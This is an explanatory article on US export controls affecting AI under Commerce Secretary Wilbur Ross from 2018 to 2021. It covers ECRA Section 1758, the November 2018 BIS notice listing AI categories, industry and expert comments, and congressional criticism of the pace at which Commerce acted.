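# US export controls on AI and other emerging technologies under Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, 2018 to 2021

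## The 2018 law and the notice that listed AI

In August 2018 Congress told the US government to identify new technologies that were essential to national security but missing from its main export control lists, and to control their export. The Department of Commerce did this work under Wilbur Ross, a former investor who was secretary from 2017 to 2021, during Donald Trump's first term. Two of its measures in those years directly concerned artificial intelligence. In November 2018 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces most export controls on civilian and dual-use items, asked for public comment on 14 fields of technology, including AI. In January 2020 it restricted exports of one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyse geospatial imagery. Some members of Congress thought the department was moving far too slowly, while industry groups worried that it would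 control far too much.

### How BIS controls exports

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. BIS licenses their export, while the State Department handles munitions and the Treasury runs sanctions. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) describe this division in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service guide. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations, which cover nearly everything of US origin.

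A company can export technology without sending it abroad. If a company in California shows controlled know-how or source code to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat that as an export to China, and the company needs a licence if it would need one to send the material there. A control on AI "technology" can therefore affect a laboratory's hiring as well as its sales. Fergusson and colleagues report that 44.2% of the licences of this type that BIS reviewed in 2019 were for Chinese nationals.

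The system centres on the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to *Classify your item*, a guide for exporters from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the code consists of a digit from 0 to 9 for the broad category, a letter from A to E for the type of product, and three digits for the particular entry. In an example from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced logic chips of the kind used for AI can fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. An item under BIS's jurisdiction that matches no entry gets the label EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

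Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its export control classification number (ECCN), where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commodity Jurisdiction*. The same machine may need a licence for one country but not for another. In 2019 about 13.7% of US exports by value were on the control list, but only 0.4%, worth $6.3 billion, needed a licence. BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible goods that year and denied just over 1% of them, though Fergusson and colleagues caution that exporters who expect a refusal may not apply.

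The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control exports by buyer as well as by item. It does this through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. A deal involving a listed organisation requires a licence, in addition to any requirement under the control list. For most entries, this covers every item under BIS's jurisdiction. EAR99 software that an American firm may sell to almost anyone in China without a licence therefore needs one if the customer is, for example, a listed subsidiary of the telecommunications company Huawei.

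To control a buyer, officials need only a name, but the buyer can work through a company with another name. In 2025, BIS wrote a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed firms. It then suspended the rule, most recently until January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). An item control applies regardless of the buyer's name, but officials must define the item exactly, which is hard for a young technology like AI.

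Most entries on the control list come from four multilateral regimes, groups of states that agree on common lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods; the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items; the other two cover missiles and nuclear supply. Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, explained in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) that the regimes exist to stop the spread of weapons and set their lists by consensus. They may take a long time to list a new commercial technology with uncertain military uses, or never do so.

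### Section 1758, step by step

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. For most of the previous 24 years, dual-use controls had rested on presidential emergency powers because Congress kept letting the older export statute lapse. ECRA gave the controls a permanent statutory basis and left most of the existing system unchanged. Its main addition, Section 1758, does not mention AI, but Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, named AI and advanced semiconductors when he explained which gaps the bill would close.

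Section 1758, now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the President to establish and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". In practice, BIS led the process. Within a month of enactment, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that the law effectively required BIS to do so.

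A technology qualifies only if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and lies outside five classes that the law on foreign investment already treats as critical:

- munitions;
- control-list items that the United States controls under multilateral regimes, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening;
- nuclear equipment and technology governed by the Department of Energy's rules;
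- nuclear facilities and material governed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules;
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Anyone with the lists can check whether a technology falls into one of these classes. It is harder to judge whether a technology is "essential", because Section 1758 does not define the word. Nor does it define "emerging" or "foundational", and those two terms caused enough trouble that Commerce eventually dropped them. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* reports that Commerce now uses the term "Section 1758 technologies". Even without a definition, "essential" is a strict requirement, because plenty of software is useful to an army without being essential to anyone's security.

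Congress did specify the sources of evidence the agencies must draw on: public information, classified information (including intelligence), information from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and its reviews of deals, and Commerce's advisory committees. It also told one of these advisory committees, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, to identify technologies that might develop over the next five or ten years. At least half of that committee's members should hold security clearances so that officials can show them the classified evidence.

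The agencies must then consider three things: how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread to other countries. The statute does not weight these factors, and a poor answer on one does not rule out a control. A technology that foreign firms already sell could still qualify, but officials would have to consider that an American restriction would probably reduce American firms' sales without keeping the technology from foreign buyers.

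The process must also include a period for public notice and comment. Congress wanted outside views on emerging and foundational technologies, although another section of ECRA lets the Bureau of Industry and Security issue export rules without asking the public first.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". The secretary must act, but has considerable discretion over how. The secretary may set the level of control after considering the countries, end uses and end users involved, and may impose interim controls by informing a company that it needs a licence. At a minimum, the secretary must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so once a technology is identified, exporting it to China ordinarily requires a licence, even if BIS controls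 it lightly elsewhere. BIS can still grant the licence, so the requirement does not amount to a ban.

The minimum licensing requirement has exceptions. The secretary need not require a licence when an American company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers, along with the accompanying technology, or when it contributes to an industry standards body. The secretary also may not use Section 1758 to control informational materials that the emergency powers law protects. If the secretary chose to waive the licence for finished items, an AI company might therefore have been able to sell the same packaged product to everyone without one, even if the methods behind it were controlled.

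The Secretary of State must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, "the applicable agency head may determine" whether national security warrants keeping the American control. This is weaker than a sunset clause because the control does not lapse automatically when the three years end.

That arrangement reflects a tension in ECRA's statement of policy. In passages that Wolf quoted to the commission, Congress said that multilateral controls are most effective and that the government should use unilateral ones only to protect specific US interests. But the statement also calls for the government to look for emerging technologies "in addition to" the traditional work of updating the multilateral regimes' lists. Congress wanted the United States to be able to impose controls first and then persuade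 its allies to adopt them.

Section 1758 requires a report on its results to CFIUS and eight congressional committees at least every 180 days. It sets no deadline for identifying the first technology and no minimum number of controls.

A control under Section 1758 automatically makes a technology "critical" for the purposes of CFIUS reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the U.S. Code lets CFIUS review even minority investments in companies that develop critical technologies, if the foreign investor gains non-public technical information, a board seat or a say in decisions about the technology. The report adds that parties to some of these deals must notify CFIUS. A start-up whose technology BIS lists may therefore have fewer investors to choose from, as well as fewer customers.

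### The notice of 19 November 2018

Three months after ECRA became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the first public step by publishing *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). This was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for comment that an agency issues before proposing a rule. It filled barely two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

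BIS listed 14 categories. Besides AI and machine learning, they were biotechnology, positioning and navigation, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance. Some had no subdivisions at all. AI had 11, as many as any two other categories put together:

| AI entry in the notice | Examples BIS gave |
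|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Modelling the brain, predicting time series, classification |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic algorithms and genetic programming |
| Reinforcement learning | None |
| Computer vision | Recognising objects, understanding images |
| Expert systems | Systems for decision support and for teaching |
| Speech and audio processing | Recognising and producing speech |
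| Natural language processing | Machine translation |
| Planning | Scheduling, playing games |
| Audio and video manipulation | Voice cloning, deepfakes |
| AI cloud technologies | None |
| AI chipsets | None |

Most of these entries are topics an AI textbook would cover. The first alone covers most of modern AI, and large language models would fall under both it and natural language processing. The last two entries instead cover the computing services and hardware on which AI runs. BIS also listed technologies that overlap with AI in other categories, putting automated analysis algorithms under data analytics, swarming under robotics, and faceprint and voiceprint technology under surveillance.

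Each entry on the Commerce Control List, or ECCN, describes an item closely enough for an exporter to decide whether a product matches it. No one could classify a product against the notice's term "reinforcement learning", and BIS did not ask anyone to. It called the categories "representative" and said it was trying to determine whether they contained specific technologies that it could control effectively without damaging American leadership. The notice itself imposed no controls, as Covington's *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018) told the law firm's clients the next day, and exports in all 14 fields continued under existing rules. Those rules restricted the technologies at issue only for embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and particular end uses and end users.

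Companies still had some reason to take the list seriously. BIS expected the process to lead to proposed rules for new ECCNs, and its criteria for what might count as essential were broad. A technology could qualify, for example, if it had "potential" uses in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or if it could give the United States a qualitative military or intelligence advantage. Much of computer vision would meet those criteria. Covington also pointed out that BIS could immediately impose interim licence requirements on particular companies without public notice.

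The bureau asked the public seven questions. The first three were how to define emerging technology, what criteria would identify the specific technologies that mattered within each category, and which sources could help find them. The next three were what other categories deserved review, how developed the technologies were in the United States and abroad, and how controls would affect American technological leadership. Last, the bureau invited suggestions for other approaches, including views on how mature a technology should be before the government considers controlling it.

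Congress's test was whether a technology is "essential" to national security. BIS used that word when it introduced the categories, but several of its questions refer to technologies "important" to national security, which is a lower bar. This was probably loose drafting, not an attempt to widen the law. Section 1758 also requires the agencies to weigh foreign development, harm to American development, and the effectiveness of controls in limiting a technology's spread. BIS asked about the first two but included no separate question about effectiveness, although it mentioned that factor in the background to the notice.

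BIS did not seek to extend its jurisdiction to "fundamental research", which broadly means research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. This excluded a great deal of AI research, because the field published much of its best work openly. BIS also did not intend to alter controls on technologies already described in the control list. It left foundational technologies for a separate notice, but asked whether emerging and foundational technologies should be treated separately.

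The public had until 19 December 2018 to comment. After several requests for more time, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the deadline to 10 January 2019, extending the comment period from 30 days to 52. Matthew Borman, the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, signed both the original notice and the extension, and Ross's name appears in neither. As secretary, Ross headed the department and was legally required to impose controls under Section 1758, but the department's wording of the 14 categories and seven questions is not evidence of what he himself thought about AI.

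## The case for narrow controls: Ross, industry and export control specialists

Ross explained his approach to export controls in speeches, mostly in general terms. In May 2018, three months before ECRA became law, he addressed BIS's annual conference, whose theme was emerging technologies and national security. In *Prepared Remarks for Secretary Wilbur Ross*, he said the government should fine-tune its controls to make it harder for China to acquire critical American technology. He said the key was to "strike the correct balance", so that controls did not impede legitimate trade or damage American innovation. He backed the bill that became ECRA, but devoted much of the speech to steel and aluminium tariffs.

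About a week after BIS published its notice in November 2018, Ross spoke to the National Competitiveness Forum, a gathering of business and research leaders. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross* (Ross, 2018), he accused China of forcing companies to hand over technology and of infiltrating American firms, universities and national laboratories. But he also spoke of "American limits to the role of government", because Washington could not dictate industrial policy as Beijing did. He did not mention the notice or export controls.

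Ross came closest to describing a policy on emerging technologies at the BIS conference of July 2019. In *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, he said the department's job was to maintain and strengthen the American advantage in leading technologies. He reminded exporters that ECRA directs agencies to avoid harming US leadership in science and industry, and said that the department sought public input and multilateral agreement when new controls seemed necessary. But he expected companies to bear some cost, saying it was wrong to trade sensitive source code for access to a foreign market, "however lucrative that market might be".

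None of the three prepared texts mentions AI. investingLive's *More comments from Commerce Sec Wilbur Ross*, from January 2018, lists AI among the sectors that China was funding under its Made in China 2025 plan, but the wording may be the website's own. Ross issued a statement touching on AI in October 2020, but the occasion was a patent office report, not an export control. In his speeches, he supported weighing commercial costs and working with allies, but did not specify how much of AI the government should control. Other people made the detailed case for controlling very little of it.

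### What the public comments said about AI

Schwarber (2019) reported in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’* that Commerce received more than 200 responses to the notice. Most of them expressed concern that broad rules could hamper innovation, according to ASME's *Department of Commerce’s Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation*.

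Several commenters argued that the AI on the list was not an emerging technology. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, asked Commerce to exclude AI and machine learning entirely. It pointed out that companies had used expert systems since the 1980s and researchers had worked on natural language processing since the 1950s. The Internet Association (2019), a trade group whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, wrote that language processing, object recognition and game playing were already in commercial use around the world. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, compared controls on openly available AI to export controls on electricity.

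The age of a field is a weak reason to exempt everything in it. Neural networks are decades old too, but a new system that uses them may do things no earlier system could. BIS had asked which specific technologies within each category mattered, and few of these commenters named any. The Internet Association said the comment period was too short to discuss particular technologies in detail.

*Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, called the inclusion of AI the "most troublesome piece" of the notice. It said that many start-ups used speech and audio processing, for example, but few did so in ways that threatened national security. Engine doubted that BIS could restrict AI exports without greatly reducing American exports in general unless it used a narrow definition. IBM, however, had itself advocated new controls on a "narrow list"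 of emerging technologies, Schwarber reports, and asked BIS to concentrate on specific, non-commercial applications.

Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, used AI as its main example of a technology whose controls would be hard to confine to one industry. It called AI "general purpose", with potential uses in nearly every part of the economy, so a broad rule would affect banks and retailers as well as technology and defence companies. The association asked the government to tailor controls narrowly, prefer multilateral controls to unilateral ones, coordinate with allies and consult industry at every step.

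It supported these requests with two precedents. The first was commercial satellites, which the United States had regulated under its munitions rules while European and other competitors faced no similar restrictions. In 2012 the State and Defense departments told Congress that this was harming the American space industry. The second was semiconductor technology. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found US policy on exports to China "unclear and inconsistent". Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not enforce similar controls, so China could still obtain the equipment, and American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones. Both cases show how a control fails when foreign firms sell the same thing. Officials would still have to determine, for each AI technology, whether foreign firms sell an equivalent. The semiconductor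 case also supports writing controls precisely, which is different from having few of them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), with which the Center for Data Innovation is affiliated, suggested that officials ask how much a technology could help an adversary's military or intelligence services, whether the target country can make it at home or buy it elsewhere, and whether the export is a finished product, an intermediate one, a process or intellectual property. ITIF argued that for much of the post-war period the United States could restrict exports without much harm to itself, because few other countries could supply replacements and its technological lead was large enough to absorb the lost sales. It said this was ending, and that in AI China was "poised to catch up and perhaps surpass U.S. firms".

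Other opponents of broad controls thought the American position was much stronger. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, from the free-market think tank of that name, Watney (2019) wrote that American companies had a significant lead in the platforms on which developers everywhere built AI, such as Google's software library TensorFlow and Amazon's cloud service. Such a lead might make controls more effective, because a country with many competitors usually cannot deny a technology to a rival. But Watney argued that keeping this dominance was worth more than denying the technology to rivals, because developers abroad who used American platforms would work within limits shaped by American attitudes to privacy and surveillance. Export controls, on this view, would help foreign platforms win those developers over.

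Universities avoided the subject of AI and concentrated on how to define an "emerging" technology. In COGR's *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five associations representing all the major American research universities and medical schools welcomed BIS's decision to leave fundamental research alone. They proposed that a technology should count as "emerging" only if BIS demonstrated that it was essential to national security, that it was required to develop an identifiable weapon, intelligence application or terrorist application, and that it would give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage. Under their proposal, the technology would also have to be unavailable abroad and not under development in any other country.

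That last condition would have ruled out controls on nearly every AI technology in the notice, since laboratories in many countries were working on all of them. The associations said their standards distilled ECRA, but the law only required officials to weigh foreign development, and the associations' stricter version made it a bar to controls. The Internet Association and Engine proposed very similar conditions, partly in the same words. The three comments probably involved some shared drafting, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than three independent ones would be.

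OpenAI joined the discussion in a later round of comments, in November 2020. It and Microsoft jointly proposed building safeguards into a technology itself to guard against harmful uses while preserving beneficial ones (Microsoft, 2020). The two companies promoted this "digitally transformed" system as a more targeted way to control exports, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft and OpenAI propose automating U.S. tech export controls* (2020). The system would narrow controls by restricting what customers could do with a product, so officials would depend less on deciding in advance which products were dangerous.

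### Taking apart a missile, and taking apart AI

Kevin Wolf, the former assistant secretary, explained to the commission in 2021 why AI is hard to fit into a control list by contrasting it with missiles. Experts can take a missile apart, he said, and determine which components, software and technologies someone needs to develop, produce or use it. Allies can then agree to control those items. Everyone understands the purpose of the control and can use it to decide which parts to include.

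Officials cannot dismantle AI as they can a physical object. Wolf described fields like AI and quantum computing as "in large part global collections of know-how using widely available items", which people create and move across borders every day. An engineer in one country might improve a published method using chips from a second country and data from a third. It is hard to say which of these an American control should cover, or whether it would affect a foreign army that can obtain the rest.

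Wolf argued that before controlling AI, officials must decide what they want to prevent, because the term "AI" does not identify which items to control in the way that "missile" does. He said neither Congress nor the Trump administration had defined "national security" clearly enough for this purpose. He did not conclude that the government should leave AI alone. Wolf was by then a partner at a law firm that advised exporters, though he testified in a personal capacity.

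The most detailed comment on AI came from Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, models, datasets and parameter weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that make up AI software. He thought a vague rule would lead conscientious researchers to share too little and let unscrupulous ones exploit the ambiguity. Software is also easy to copy and steal. He made exceptions for a few products that authoritarian governments could readily misuse, including tools for automated censorship and for mass surveillance with biometric data.

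Matheny's colleague Carrick Flynn later offered a way to decide where such exceptions should stop. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) compared general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop, and the systems that developers trained for particular tasks, often with expensive data, to the specialised tools made there. American companies had put most of the general-purpose software online for anyone to use, so a control was unlikely to stop its spread. The owners of the specialised systems wanted to prevent copying, and existing rules already covered the sensitive ones.

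The distinction has since become harder to apply. Flynn assumed that each trained system served a single, narrow purpose, but one large language model can write software, translate documents and answer questions about chemistry. Developers also keep the weights of many such models private, so officials can no longer assume that general-purpose AI is freely available.

Matheny's case rested only partly on that assumption, because he also recommended controlling chip-making equipment, which the government could do effectively. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, which take extremely complex equipment to make. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced well over 90% of the world's supply of this equipment. A single set of the latest lithography equipment, which prints circuits on silicon, cost $120 million and was too large and fragile to smuggle easily. The three allies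 could therefore withhold equipment that China would struggle to replace.

He opposed controls on the chips themselves at that stage, because they might encourage China to make its own. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. After American controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, he wrote, China used a domestic design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The example is persuasive only if China would otherwise have continued to depend on Intel, which is uncertain because its government already wanted a domestic chip industry.

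### The cost of acting alone

Wolf accepted that unilateral controls are quick, but said that they usually become counterproductive in the end. If allies do not adopt the same control, their companies sell the product instead and spend part of the income on research. The American company has less to spend on its next version, and in a field that changes quickly it may fall behind. The country that Washington was worried about still gets the technology. Wolf made an exception for human rights, where he thought the United States should often refuse to supply a product even if others would.

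Merely preparing a control may have a similar effect. Wolf warned that companies may move research abroad to avoid a rule if officials announce their plans too far in advance. This creates a problem for anyone who wants both narrow controls and thorough consultation, as most of the commenters did, because the more openly BIS explains what it might restrict, the more time companies have to leave.

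Researchers may also leave if a broad AI control requires laboratories to get licences for their own foreign staff. Matheny noted that immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers, and expected some leading researchers to go elsewhere. The Internet Association argued that a licence requirement often works as a ban, because companies make hiring and research decisions too quickly to wait for a licence. It asked BIS to exempt transfers within American companies, including those to foreign employees. That would have protected recruitment but left a gap in the controls, because employees can take a controlled technique to their next job.

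These were forecasts, often from organisations whose members would bear the cost of new rules, and they could not be tested in January 2019 because there was no AI control under Section 1758. The argument remains current. In a law review article that uses the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek as a case study, Cremean (2026) argues that regulators should keep considering AI controls under ECRA but must write them narrowly.

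### Civil-military fusion

The case for narrow controls is weakest where civilian products can reach the military, a problem Ross himself raised. In his July 2019 speech he warned of China's "civil-military fusion strategy", under which civilian companies and research institutions share technology with the armed forces. He said this "cannot be tolerated" and that the department was updating its policies in response. But if a civilian company may pass what it buys to the army, a product's commercial purpose is a poor guide to where it will end up. A rule limited to AI with an identifiable military use would not cover an image-recognition system that sorts holiday photographs, even though the same system may also help a soldier to find a target.

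Requiring multilateral agreement makes the difficulty worse. Wolf told the commission that the existing regimes generally have no mandate to deal with fusion policies involving widely available commercial technology, and that most allies' laws follow the regimes. A government that waited for multilateral agreement might never control the exports that worried Ross. Wolf proposed that the United States persuade small groups of allies that produce a given technology to expand their laws together, which he expected to take years.

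James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) proposed narrowing some controls by user rather than by technology. In CSIS's *Comments to the Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, he agreed that open AI research should stay free of controls and that the United States gained more than it lost from Chinese students and engineers. But he doubted that officials could set useful technical thresholds for fast-changing technologies. For those, he favoured a broad control on exports to listed Chinese military and security users, with civilian trade left largely open. He also warned against using the lack of agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement as an excuse for doing nothing.

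Fusion also complicates this approach because officials must still work out which civilian buyers serve the military, which Lewis acknowledged was difficult. Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department official, took a much less permissive view, telling a House committee that Congress should free export policy towards China from "narrowly defined capabilities that easily evade controls" (Coonen, 2023).

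But a broader rule would not necessarily work better. A Chinese military laboratory can download a free software library whether or not American law classifies it as sensitive. Military-civil fusion weakens the claim that only items with a clear military use deserve control, but the practical objections to controlling published software remain. It gives the government more reason to look for items it can withhold, such as the chip-making equipment in Matheny's comment, which a Chinese factory would need whether its customers were civilian or military.

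## The dispute over whether Commerce carried out the law

Congress wrote Section 1758 as a substitute for stronger powers that it had planned to give CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investments. David Hanke (2021) described that bargain in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. As a Senate aide, he had helped draft the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), the companion law that expanded CFIUS's authority.

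The original bill, introduced in November 2017, would have let CFIUS review some joint ventures based abroad. An American manufacturer could form a venture in China, contribute its intellectual property and train its partner's engineers, giving the partner an industrial capability that CFIUS might never have let it buy. Export rules often allowed this because Commerce had already decontrolled some of the technology, including older generations of semiconductors. American companies with large operations in China fought the provision until its sponsors dropped it. Congress instead told Commerce to identify and control "foundational" technologies.

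Section 1758's provision on "emerging" technologies concerned start-ups. A Defense Department study had found that Chinese investors took part in 10% to 16% of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017, including deals in AI. FIRRMA allowed CFIUS to review minority investments in technology companies, but only if the company worked with a "critical" technology. The Senate's version of the bill would have let CFIUS decide which additional technologies were essential to national security, but House negotiators gave that decision to Commerce.

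Until BIS controlled a technology, CFIUS could do little about minority stakes in the companies developing it. Hanke gave the example of a Chinese state-owned company that buys 10% of a machine-learning firm in Silicon Valley and takes a seat on its board. If no export control covered the firm's technology, CFIUS could not review the deal. He called this a worst case that might be unlikely.

Hanke worked for FIRRMA's author, Senator John Cornyn, so his account of what Congress wanted mainly reflects what the Senate sponsors wanted. He says himself that opponents of the original bill preferred Commerce because it worried less about technology flowing to China. Congress accepted their choice of agency, so it had probably not agreed on how aggressive the controls should be. The gap was also narrower than the example suggests, because CFIUS could still review deals that gave a foreign investor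 control of a company, as well as minority stakes in companies holding certain sensitive personal data about Americans.

### Two years between the notices

Senators were asking about progress within a year of the law's passage. The Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020) records a July 2019 hearing to which the administration sent no witness. Senator Jon Tester said neither party should tolerate that. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS, asked the senators to give the law time. He said it was hard to write a precise rule for an emerging technology before the technology had specific uses. Controls on foundational technologies might come too late, he said, because foreign companies usually sold them too. For example, China wanted older chips for consumer goods and would doubtless buy them elsewhere if American companies stopped selling them.

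In November 2019 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Ross that AI and quantum computing "could be key components of future warfare" (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Schumer Urge Commerce Department to Implement Export Controls*, 2019). They asked whether Commerce had set up a regular working group with other departments and developed any interim controls, or whether companies were still transferring these technologies as they had before the law. The senators acknowledged that the work was technically difficult and that Commerce had staffing problems. They wrote that Section 1758 "mandates" interim controls, but the law only permits them. Still, comments on the first notice had closed ten months earlier, and BIS had not yet controlled any AI technology under the section.

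The main events up to the end of Ross's term were:

| Date | Event | Months after ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | BIS asks for comments on emerging technologies | 3 |
| January 2019 | The comment period ends | 5 |
| July 2019 | Ross promises an advisory committee on emerging technology | 11 |
| October 2019 | BIS adds Chinese AI companies to the Entity List | 14 |
| January 2020 | BIS controls one kind of geospatial imagery software | 17 |
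| May 2020 | The advisory committee meets for the first time | 21 |
| August 2020 | BIS asks for comments on foundational technologies | 24 |
| October 2020 | Ross announces a total of 37 emerging technology controls | 26 |
| January 2021 | Ross leaves office, with no foundational technology identified | 29 |

The advisory committee's delay is the hardest of these to defend. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a paper by a policy analyst on the commission's staff, reports that BIS began recruiting members in August 2018 and that Ross chose 19 people from industry and universities. The committee took 21 months to hold its first meeting. By June 2021 it had met twice more, without any apparent conclusions. The August 2020 notice asked the public how to define "foundational technologies", two years after Congress had used the term, but did not suggest any such technologies. It drew 54 comments.

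Rafaelof concluded that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Without finished lists, she argued, CFIUS could not easily identify the riskiest deals. She cited research showing that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. That figure covers investors from every country, so it is a poor measure of how much sensitive technology reached China. Her paper also notes that in May 2020 CFIUS, even without such a list, stopped Ekso Bionics, a Californian maker of robotic exoskeletons, from entering a joint venture with Chinese investors.

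Two weeks after the paper came out, ten Republican senators, including Cotton and Cornyn, wrote to Ross's successor, Gina Raimondo. They complained that BIS had left many of the 45 technologies in its 2018 notice uncontrolled, and warned that Congress might give export control powers to another department if the delay continued. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues Call on Department of Commerce to Implement Export Control Laws* (2021) contains the full letter. The senators treated the notice as a list of technologies that needed controls, although BIS had presented it as a set of examples for discussion.

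Several critics compared Commerce with the Treasury, which leads CFIUS. The Treasury started a pilot programme within 60 days of FIRRMA's enactment and had its final rules in force by February 2020. But the Treasury was mostly writing procedures for reviewing deals, while Commerce had to decide which technologies to control. Commerce was also not solely responsible, because Section 1758 puts the President in charge of the process for identifying those technologies.

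### Ross's count of 37

Ross answered the charge of inaction in October 2020. He said the department had "already imposed controls on more than three dozen emerging technologies". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gives the exact total as 37 and itemises it:

- 24 chemicals that can serve as ingredients for chemical weapons;
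- six items added that month: hybrid 3D printing and machining tools, software for making the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips, digital forensics tools, software for monitoring communications, and sub-orbital spacecraft;
- seven others: microwave transistors, software for keeping operations running, post-quantum cryptography, underwater transducers, air-launch platforms, single-use chambers for growing biological cultures, and the geospatial imagery software.

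Only the geospatial software was AI. The lithography software and the wafer technology are used to make the advanced chips that AI needs. BIS had listed 11 entries under AI in its 2018 notice, and two years later it had controlled one narrow application.

The department's total of 37 technologies also depends on how they are counted. Nearly two-thirds are chemical precursors, and chemicals were not among the notice's 14 categories. If the department had counted the precursors as a single technology, its total would have been 14.

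A bigger problem is that most of the controls had multilateral support, while Congress had asked for the search for emerging technologies to come "in addition to" the usual updating of the regimes' lists. The department marked only the geospatial software as unilateral. The six October controls implemented decisions the Wassenaar Arrangement had made in December 2019, and the department said most of the earlier controls had multilateral support too. BIS would ordinarily have added items agreed at Wassenaar to its control list even without Section 1758, and the law on foreign investment already treated such items as critical.

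Still, Congress also wanted multilateral controls, so any of the 36 items that American officials proposed because of the new law would count as results of it. Hanke estimated that a control can take two or three years to pass through Wassenaar, and BIS published the first of its notices in 2019, so work on the earliest items had probably begun before ECRA. Work on the October 2020 items could have started later. Ross's figure is accurate as a count of new controls, but only the control on geospatial software clearly went beyond the traditional process.

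### Wolf on pace and money

Wolf gave the Trump administration credit for the multilateral controls and disagreed with the critics about what the law required. He pointed out that Section 1758 calls for an ongoing process of adding items to the Commerce Control List and does not require separate lists of emerging and foundational technologies. He suggested that BIS tag the relevant entries to satisfy people who expected such lists. The text of the law supports him. Rafaelof, whose status table gives "finalize list" as the remaining step, applied a stricter test than Congress wrote.

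Wolf also doubted that anyone could yet say whether BIS was moving "too slow, too fast, or just right", because nobody had defined "national security" for controls aimed at Chinese policies on commercial technology. He wanted a senior official to announce a definition that the agencies could use for years. His model was a speech by Robert Gates, defence secretary under President Obama, which officials had kept returning to during an earlier reform of export controls.

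This helps explain why BIS found it hard to choose AI technologies to control, but it is a weak defence of the administration as a whole. Wolf himself said that Congress had left the definition of national security to the executive branch, and that the Trump administration had not supplied one. Some of the delays also had nothing to do with the definition, since BIS could have convened its advisory committee or asked the public about foundational technologies without one. Wolf said he did not know why the second notice had taken more than two years.

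His point about funding is better supported. He told the commission that BIS and the other export control agencies had received little more than cost-of-living increases, and that Congress should pay for work it considered a priority. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit for Congress, shows that the part of BIS that reviews licences and writes rules had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024. BIS as a whole grew from 403 positions to 585 over that period, but nearly all of the growth went to enforcement and to a new office that protects communications supply chains.

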